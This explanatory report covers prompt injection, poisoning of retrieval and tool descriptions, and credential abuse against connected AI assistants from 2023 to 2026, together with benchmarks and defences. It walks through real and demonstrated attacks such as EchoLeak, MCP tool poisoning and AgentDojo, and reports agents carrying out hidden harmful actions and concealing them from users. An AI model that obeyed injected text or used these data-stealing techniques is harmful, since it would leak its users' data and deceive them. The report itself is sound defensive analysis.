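The bank could use the same method to find out whether its assistant favours one insurer, by swapping the insurers' names in questions about otherwise identical policies. To find the cause, it could keep the question the same and change one part of the system at a time. If the preference disappears when the bank clears the assistant's memory, the bias was probably stored there. If not, the bank could try an older system prompt or turn off web search. A preference that remains after all these changes is likely to be in the model's weights.

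Paired prompts can reveal a bias only if the tester includes the affected name, and real differences between two companies can justify different answers. Paired prompts also miss a bias that doesn't depend on the name in the question, such as Grok's remarks about South Africa or the fast-food advertising that appeared after fine-tuning. Reading a random sample of ordinary answers is more likely to reveal this kind of bias.

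## Abuse of the links between models and other software, 2023 to 2026

An attacker who manipulates a chatbot can slant its answers. If the chatbot's owner has connected it to email, files or business systems, the attacker may also be able to steal data or change records. The three main methods are hiding instructions in content that reaches the model through a link, supplying a hostile connector, and using the link's own credentials. Researchers have shown that hidden instructions can steer commercial assistants, and in the best-documented cases the companies fixed the flaws before any known theft. The attacks on postmark-mcp users and Salesloft Drift customers did reach real victims, and neither needed to deceive a model.

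### What happens in a tool call

A language model only produces text. A separate program, which MCP calls the host, supplies the model's input and acts on its output. For example, a loan officer might ask the bank's assistant whether the applicant in case 4107 has sent a payslip.

1. The host puts together one long text containing the system prompt, a name and description for each available tool, the conversation so far and the officer's question.
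2. The model returns a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as "list documents" and "case 4107".
3. The host may ask the officer for approval, then passes the request to the program that runs the tool. In MCP, this program is a server.
4. The server contacts the loan system, using whatever credentials the bank gave it, and returns the result.
5. The host adds the result to the long text and runs the model again. The model either answers the officer or requests another tool.

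Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024. When a host connects to a server, the server sends descriptions of its tools in ordinary language, and the host passes them to the model. Within a year there were tens of thousands of MCP servers, as Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *MCPTox*.

The loan system checks the credentials that come with a request but can't check who originated it. The credentials may be the officer's own or belong to a shared account that can open every case. Brauchler (2024), of the security company NCC Group, warns in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* that an attacker who can steer a model can use any interface open to it, including functions that the attacker's own account couldn't reach. He advises designers to treat the model as a potential attacker. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has authority but can be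 tricked into using it for the wrong person.

Prompt injection can steer the model because, by step 5, the system prompt, the officer's question and the words on the payslip are all tokens in one sequence. Developers can label the parts, and training can teach a model to give the system prompt more weight than a document, but nothing enforces this learned tendency. Databases had a similar problem, which programmers solved by sending the command separately from the customer's details, so that the database never treats a name as a command. A language model has no such separation. If the payslip contains an instruction to retrieve other applicants' files, the model may request those files, and the host can't detect from the request that the payslip prompted it.

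The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in April 2025 that data theft becomes possible when a system combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. The bank's assistant has access to loan records and reads payslips from strangers. Even if it can only draft emails for an officer to send, a picture that loads from the internet can be enough to send information out.

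### Instructions hidden in web pages and emails

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this kind of attack, the attacker puts instructions where someone else's model is likely to read them, such as on a web page or in an email. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model.

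Researchers tested an attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions hidden in the page made the chatbot try to learn the user's real name. It asked a user who claimed to be a journalist whether they wrote under a pen name, and later offered a link that would have sent the name to the attacker. The instructions set only the goal, and the model came up with the persuasion itself. Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known trick for getting around its rules, but it accepted the same text from a web page.

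Greshake and colleagues also built mock applications with tools for email, search and memory. In one, an incoming email made the assistant forward the same email to everyone in the user's address book, so it could spread like a computer worm. In tests on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, instructions in one file could influence suggestions in another, but the attack was much less effective inside larger programs. The researchers demonstrated these attacks without reporting how often they succeeded, and the mock applications couldn't contact real systems.

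*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, that could let an attacker steal a user's data. A phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters the user couldn't see. The attacker would get the data only if the user clicked the link. A researcher reported the flaw in early 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

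### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

In January 2025, Aim Security found a way to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything, and named the attack EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It follows the instructions and adds a picture to its answer, with confidential information in the picture's web address. When the employee's software tries to load the picture, the request sends that information to the attacker.

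Microsoft had defences at several of these points. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule limited which sites pictures could load from. The researchers got past all of them. "Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, but in this account the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

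The attack could expose any text that Copilot was working with. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, this included the whole chat history, any files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's and organisation's names. The attack did not give direct access to every file the company owned.

An Aim co-founder told Goldman (2025), for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft first attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. The company completed the fix on its own servers that month and published an advisory on June 11. It said no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a working AI product, but the evidence is a demonstration by researchers, not an attack on a victim.

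Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox, add it to a web address and visit that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network might not have seen it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

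Such products still need repairs. On May 7, 2026, Microsoft published an advisory headed *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Either prompt injection or an ordinary access-control mistake can cause this kind of flaw, so the heading alone is not enough to count the advisory as a second EchoLeak.

### Poisoned document stores

Text that reaches a model through a link can do harm even if it contains no instructions. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds relevant texts in a document store and gives them to the model with the question. An attacker who can add texts to the store can supply the model with false information.

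The system converts the question *Q* and each text *T* into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how well they match, often by

score = *f*(*Q*) · *g*(*T*)

where *f* and *g* are the programs that compute the embeddings. If a question's embedding is (3, 1), a genuine policy document at (2, 2) scores 8 and a false one at (3, 1) scores 10. A system that retrieves only one text will pick the false one. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, and systems usually retrieve several texts.

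*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a poisoned text must resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and must also make the model give the attacker's answer. Each text had a separate part for each of these conditions. The attacker couldn't see the stored texts or query the model, and in the simpler version of the attack knew nothing about the retrieval program either.

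The researchers added five poisoned texts per question for 100 questions in each of three public datasets. The system retrieved five texts per question and used Google's PaLM 2 model. The table compares how often the system gave the attacker's answer under the simpler version of the attack and under two alternatives: texts with only the false information, and texts that instruct the model to give the false answer.

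| Dataset | Genuine texts in the store | Both parts | False information only | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 69% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 57% | 71% |

Results for GPT-4 were similar, between 92% and 97%. The size of the store gave little protection because the model receives only the texts retrieved from it. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved texts were poisoned, so the model received almost no accurate text alongside them.

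*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when poisoned texts outnumber texts with the correct answer among those retrieved. If the bank's assistant retrieved 20 texts, five poisoned ones could make up at most a quarter of them. An attacker might then need more poisoned texts for every question, and someone might notice near-copies filling up the store.

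The tests also used questions with short factual answers, and the models are now old. Without an attack, the system answered only 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. But an attacker often needs to change the answer to just one question. An employee who can edit the bank's lending policies could add five notes with a false income limit, and the assistant might repeat it to every loan officer who asks. A filter that looks for injected instructions would miss the notes because they contain none. Zou and colleagues tried rewording the questions and looking for unusual text, and judged both defences insufficient.

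The damage is easier to undo than damage from poisoned training data. Once the bank finds the false notes, it can delete them without having to change the model's weights.

### Hostile tool descriptions

A connector's supplier can influence a model before anyone uses the connector, because the host gives the model the tool descriptions in step 1. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* of April 2025 called this tool poisoning. The company, which sells security software for AI agents, demonstrated it on the coding assistant Cursor with a tool that appeared to add two numbers but had further instructions in its description. Cursor then read a file of credentials and a private key from the user's computer and sent them to the tool as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window showed a simplified version that hid the stolen key.

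In a second demonstration, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a hostile server. The hostile server's description contained a false rule about how to send email, and Cursor sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack worked without running the hostile server's tool, so a log of the tools used would have listed only the trusted one.

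Approving a server once may not help, because its owner can change the descriptions later. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. A technician at the bank might read and approve a harmless description on Monday, and the server could send a different one on Friday. These were all demonstrations, and Invariant Labs reported no victims.

Wang and colleagues measured how often tool poisoning works. They took 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers and wrote poisoned descriptions to go with them, checking that one of the genuine tools could carry out each harmful action. They then gave a model the tool list and an innocent request, and counted the attack as successful if the model returned a call to a genuine tool that would carry out the harmful action. The average success rate across 20 set-ups was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

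The most effective descriptions, which worked 46.7% of the time, changed one input of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. Descriptions that triggered a separate harmful action worked 36.7% of the time when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and 26.7% when the user asked for something else. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed input is harder for a model to recognise as wrong because the user wanted the action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases.

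The paper concludes that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Its results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models only partly support this. The table shows the attack success rate with and without reasoning, where the model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

| Qwen3 model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
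| 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made every model more vulnerable, but size had no consistent effect. The 14B model resisted better than the 8B one, and the 235B model better than the 32B one.

The wording of a description also mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues moved attack texts written for tool results into descriptions, the success rate on the 8B model fell to almost zero. A tool result is the latest thing the model has read, but a description is one of many, and the attacker needs to specify in it when the instruction applies. Testing only one of these places can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

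Wang and colleagues recorded the calls that models requested, some of which a host or a careful user might have stopped, so the rates don't measure completed thefts. They counted only valid outputs. The number of test cases is unclear, because the paper gives a total of 1,348 but its counts for the three kinds of attack add up to 1,497. All the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for those in use in late 2026.

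### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, real users could install a malicious connector from npm, a public collection of JavaScript software. The connector was an MCP server called postmark-mcp, published by someone unaffiliated with Postmark, a service that companies use to send emails such as receipts and password resets. The first fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

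Koi Security, which discovered the change, published its findings on September 25. Postmark confirmed that the package was stealing emails and was not an official product. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604*, an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also lists version 1.0.16 as the first malicious one. Postmark wrote that the attacker had built trust over 15 versions, but this may have taken only about two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17.

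Nobody knows how many emails the attacker received. Koi estimated from weekly downloads that the package may have exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails, but the true number may be smaller, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*. Paubox, an email security company, puts total downloads at 1,643. That is an upper limit on installations rather than a count of victims, because one person can download a package several times and never use it.

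The package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted its developer, but it stayed on computers where people had already installed it. Those users had to delete it themselves and replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email.

The attack did not depend on tricking the model. An assistant could choose the right tool, enter the right recipient and truthfully report that it had sent the email, because the theft happened in step 4, inside the server's code. Even a model with a perfect score on MCPTox would have offered no protection. The same line of code would have worked in an ordinary email program.

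### The Salesloft Drift breach

An attacker who has a link's credentials can bypass both the model and the connector. These credentials are often OAuth tokens, strings of characters that let one program access another without a password. A customer approves the link once, and the service issues a token. Any program that presents this token gets the same access, usually without another login or security code.

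Drift is a chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many linked it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Google's threat intelligence team reported that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between August 8 and 18, 2025. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

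Several victims confirmed the theft. The internet company Cloudflare said the attacker had copied text from its customer support cases. It found 104 of its own access tokens in that text and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. Customers sometimes paste keys into support requests, so an attacker who steals access to one system can gain access to others.

Salesloft, which owns Drift, worked with Salesforce to cancel the tokens on August 20. Google then found that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to enter a small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. Investigators traced the breach to Salesloft's GitHub account, which the attacker had been able to use since March. From there the attacker reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

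The attacker sent requests to Salesforce with valid tokens and did not use Drift's chatbot, so testing the chatbot against prompt injection could not have prevented the theft. Only step 4 of a tool call took place, so the attacker needed no hidden instruction or poisoned description. The attack also didn't require a flaw in Salesforce's software, which gave the data to a program that appeared to be Drift.

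The harm from a stolen token depends on what the token gives access to. If the bank's assistant has a token for all 40,000 loan files, a thief who steals it can copy them all, even if the assistant opens only 60 a day. A token limited to one officer's 30 open cases would expose only those cases. Broad access also makes the other attacks worse, because the assistant's credentials limit what a hostile payslip can make it fetch.

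Stolen credentials also helped OpenAI's agents move through Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and would have worked just as well for a person.

Because a stolen token is valid, the service that receives it may have no reason to raise an alarm. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends that the owner of an AI agent log each tool call, the identity used to make it and the data it was meant to reach. The bank could compare this log with the loan system's records. A request in those records that matches no call by the assistant probably came from someone else using its credentials.

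## Integration testing and limits on connected models, 2024 to 2026

A log can expose a stolen token only after the thief has used it. Integration testing looks for weaknesses earlier by running the model with its connected software and feeding it hostile content. Testing the model alone shows how often it requests a harmful tool call, but not whether the host would pass on the request, whether the loan system would accept it, or whether the approval window would give the officer enough information to refuse. It also wouldn't catch a connector like postmark-mcp. Testers would find the extra copies by sending mail through a dummy email service and listing every recipient.

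### A test plan for an assistant with email and file access

Suppose the bank's assistant can read and send email and open files. The testers build a copy of the system with invented customers and credentials that work nowhere else. Each file contains a unique made-up account number, so if one appears in an outgoing message, the testers know which file leaked. They first run ordinary tasks without any attack, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass most security tests. Then they run the tests in the table.

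| Test | What the testers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool output | Return half a file, an empty result, an error message or a reply of enormous length | The assistant reports the problem, invents nothing and doesn't send the same email twice |
| Hostile text in each source | Hide instructions in an email's subject, its body, an attachment, a shared file and a file name, one at a time | The assistant finishes the user's task and does nothing else |
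| Changed tool description | Alter one sentence of an approved description | The host blocks the tool until someone approves the new text |
| Revoked credential | Cancel the assistant's token in the middle of a task | The next request fails, and the assistant doesn't switch to another credential |
| Any change of model, system prompt or connector | Repeat all the tests, including the ordinary tasks | The results are no worse than before |

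Testers should check the mailbox and the files instead of relying on what the assistant says it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most scenarios required attackers to make an assistant do something harmful and hide it from the user in the final answer. Participants succeeded thousands of times.

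Even a small change can justify repeating the tests. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that adding threatening words to tools' names changed the attack success rate considerably on MCPTox, the test of poisoned tool descriptions. On another benchmark, it had little effect on attacks but may have changed how many ordinary tasks the model completed. OWASP recommends logging the model and prompt versions with each request, which would help the bank trace a new failure to a particular change.

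### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) became the standard early test of connected models. It simulates an office with email, a calendar and files, as well as a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 cases. For example, the bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which make 144 cases.

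In each case, the attacker's instruction is in data that the model has to read to do the user's task. The model chooses its own tool calls, which change the simulated accounts. A program then examines the accounts to decide whether the model completed the user's task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. The researchers didn't use a language model as the judge, because text that fools the assistant might fool the judge too.

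The table gives results for five of the ten models in the first round.

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 51% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 50% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 52% | 11% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 35% | 8% |

Attacks generally succeeded more often against more capable models. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. Claude 3 Opus was an exception. It completed almost as many tasks as GPT-4o, but about a quarter as many attacks succeeded against it.

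The standard attack text addressed the model and the user by name, so the attacker's knowledge also mattered. Getting either name wrong cut the success rate on GPT-4o from about 46% to below 24%, which was lower than the rate with no names.

Success rates also varied widely with the attacker's goal. Attacks in the Slack workspace succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-4o. One travel attack required the model to book an expensive hotel and also email the user's personal details to the attacker. It never succeeded, but the model often did one of the two. A strict score counts this as a failure for the attacker, although the user has an unwanted booking or has lost private data. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore adds a relaxed score, which also counts attempts at the harmful action with wrong or missing details.

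Debenedetti and colleagues tested several defences on GPT-4o. A program that scanned tool results for injected instructions cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but it raised many false alarms, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 50% to 21%. With another defence, a "tool filter", the model read no outside text until it had chosen the tools that the task required, and it could use no others. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, and the model still completed 56% of tasks under attack. The tool filter can't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the cases. For example, an assistant that needs the payment tool to pay a bill can also use it to pay the attacker.

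### New attacks and harder tasks

A model that resists AgentDojo's original attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best original attack succeeded 11% of the time in the office environment. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against this model and tried them on the rest, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the testers hadn't designed them for those.

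By 2026, AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on some new models. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried it on two current models, in 20 banking cases each, and it never succeeded. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AgentDyn* that many newer models were probably trained on such widely used attacks. If so, the attack may fail only because the model has been trained to recognise the test.

Competitions avoid this problem because people keep inventing new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues describe one in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and beat every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even Opus failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they needed, so most real attackers would probably do worse per attempt.

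Attacks that beat a strong model often worked on weaker ones. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) notes the same pattern and concludes that security tests have to keep changing. A bank would learn most from the attacks that beat the strongest models, but the organisers published only 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen and failed against every closed model. Others can ask the organisers to run the full set. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026.

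AgentDyn makes the ordinary tasks harder, rather than the attacks. Li and colleagues noticed that a model can plan 91 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in advance, and that the outside text in AgentDojo rarely contains instructions the model should follow. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by forbidding any change of plan and ignoring all instructions in outside text. Real websites contain useful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks include such instructions and require the model to change its plan along the way. They average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Combined with 28 attackers' goals, they make 560 cases. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o.

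| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filters outside text | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| ProtectAI | Filters outside text | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Tool filter | Fixes the list of tools in advance | 8% | 5% | 4% |
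| DRIFT | Plans in advance, then checks any change to the plan | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Fixes every step in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defences that blocked nearly all the attacks also kept the models from completing most of their tasks. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama that Meta trained to ignore instructions in outside data, best balanced security and usefulness. It completed 53% of tasks under attack, and 9% of attacks succeeded.

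The results are probably worse than a bank would see in practice. Li and colleagues told the assistants to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because otherwise they kept stopping. This made the defences easier to compare but removed a safeguard that many real assistants have.

### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose the bank's testers make 300 attack attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is

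(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest success rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 attempts, *p* is about 1%. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at this rate, for example by sending 100 emails at almost no cost, has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts, none successful | The true rate could still be | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
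|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The 20 cases per model in *aiAuthZ* can't rule out a success rate of 14%. In the same study, marking outside text as data seemed to make one model more vulnerable, since two of 20 attacks then succeeded, but *aiAuthZ* warns that this may be due to chance.

Real attempts are not fully independent. CAISI tried attacks for five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been almost 100%. It stopped at 80% because some goals were much harder than others, so the bank should report each goal separately. Sending a harmless email to a stranger and running the attacker's program on an employee's computer also shouldn't count equally in an average.

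The calculation also covers only attacks like the ones in the test. Three thousand failures of an old attack are little evidence that a new one will fail, as the jump from 11% to 81% showed.

### The dispute over prompt firewalls

Prompt firewalls, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, are often small language models themselves. Vendors advertise high detection rates, but a buyer also needs to know the false alarm rate. Suppose a firewall catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless documents. If a bank receives 10,000 documents a day and five are hostile, the firewall will block about 100 harmless documents along with the hostile ones.

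*CT0* (2026) measured successful attacks and completed tasks on AgentDojo, using two fixed attacks. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded in 16 of 64 cases, and the assistant completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks. One version of the guard model reduced successful attacks to 4 but also reduced completed tasks to 13. Another version let 2 attacks through and left 22 tasks completed, so filtering doesn't have to disrupt ordinary tasks this much. A simple filter that searched for fixed text patterns stopped every attack, but the assistant completed only 18 of 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without the filter.

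These tests used attacks that didn't adapt to the filter. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 research in which attackers who did adapt got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains one reason. An attacker can disguise an instruction as a puzzle or role-play that the main model can interpret but a small filter model can't. A filter as capable as the main model could interpret it too, but would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares these filters to the firewalls that protect ordinary websites, which catch known attacks but don't replace secure software.

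In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection completely. The fix that worked for SQL injection in databases has no equivalent for language models, because a language model only predicts the next token. Developers use training and filters to try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model doesn't have.

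David C says that marking outside text as data can help make attacks harder. But he advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can always reword an instruction, and warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He recommends that designers use ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model has. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

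The evidence supports using a filter as one layer of protection, provided the bank measures how much ordinary work the filter blocks, but it isn't grounds for giving an assistant more access because it has a filter.

### Limits that hold even if the model is fooled

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* for 2026 covers much more than filtering. Giskard (2025), an AI testing company, lists the ten entries: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The email attack on Copilot would count as goal hijack and postmark-mcp as a supply-chain vulnerability. The theft of the Drift tokens is harder to classify. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes identity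 and privilege abuse as agents reusing, escalating or leaking credentials, but the Drift attacker took the tokens without going through an agent.

The list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which the security company Aikido summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. This adds to least privilege, which limits permissions. For example, an assistant with permission to send email may still have to ask before sending each message.

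**Least privilege.** David C passes on a rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An applicant can't open other people's loan files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to open them while it reads the applicant's payslip. To do this, the bank could have one process read the payslip with no other tools and return only a few fields, such as the employer and monthly pay, in a fixed format.

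**Short-lived credentials.** A token that expires after 15 minutes is much less useful to a thief than one that lasts for months. Short-lived tokens wouldn't have fully protected Drift's customers, because an attacker inside the system that issues or renews tokens may be able to get new ones. The bank also needs a way to cancel access immediately. OWASP advises doing this in the infrastructure rather than in the agent, so that it works even while an attacker controls the agent.

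**Approved and pinned tools.** When someone approves a tool, the host can save a hash of its name, description and list of inputs, and refuse the tool if the hash changes. This stops a supplier from quietly replacing a harmless description, but it would not have caught postmark-mcp, whose harmful line was in the code. The bank should therefore also pin the exact version of any connector it installs, though it can't pin code that runs on the supplier's server.

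**Confirmation before consequential actions.** The host should build the approval window from the tool call, showing the recipient, amount and attachments in full, because a manipulated model may describe the call misleadingly. Cursor's window failed in Invariant Labs' test because it left out the input that contained the stolen key. Officers who are asked for approval too often would also learn to click without reading, so the bank could let the assistant read files freely and require approval only before it sends, pays or deletes something.

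**Restrictions on outbound data.** The host can limit which addresses the assistant may write to and which websites it may contact, and can refuse to load external images. Strict limits also block some legitimate work. In *aiAuthZ*, a list of approved payees cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked a genuine first payment to someone new. The gateway enforcing the list also stopped seven harmful calls that the two models made under attack, including payments and two password changes. Asking an officer to approve each new payee would probably keep most of the protection and block less legitimate work.

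Researchers can test limits like these properly by assuming that the model has already failed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) did this in AgentDojo's four environments by issuing the attacker's tool calls directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. In 609 cases, no attempt to send out private data succeeded, but 18 other attacks did. Some such failures are hard to avoid because an attack may use only tools and permissions that the user's task requires.

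The bank can also monitor for actions that the limits block. Attackers usually need several attempts to succeed, so David C recommends watching for failed tool calls. OWASP suggests alerts when an agent has many requests refused or performs a sensitive action just after reading outside text.

### CaMeL and the separation of instructions from data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, builds several of these limits into the design of the assistant. It keeps the user's instructions apart from untrusted text:

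1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the program needs. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, such as a rule that private data may not go to an address found in an outside document.

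Suppose an officer asks the assistant to email Ana the name of the employer on a payslip. The program opens the payslip, extracts the name and sends it to Ana. Hidden text in the payslip can't add a step that opens another customer's file, because the first model never reads that text. But the text could still make the second model extract the wrong employer. Debenedetti and colleagues had already pointed out in 2024 that isolating a model from its tools doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

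*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. If a sandbox allows email, a manipulated model can put secrets into a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it tracks where the contents came from. But CaMeL's interpreter runs a restricted form of Python, and some of the language's flexible features make it hard to prove in advance that no data will leak.

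Li and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and completed a large share of the tasks. On AgentDyn, it stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four models tested, because the program couldn't adapt to what the assistant found along the way. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as fully specified by the user's request. It did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn because doing so would have required writing extensive policies for each environment.

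Writing those policies may be worthwhile for a task the bank repeats thousands of times, such as comparing the income on a payslip with the figure in an application. CaMeL can plan almost nothing from a request to "do whatever this customer's email asks", which is also the kind of request that gives a hostile email the most influence over an ordinary assistant.
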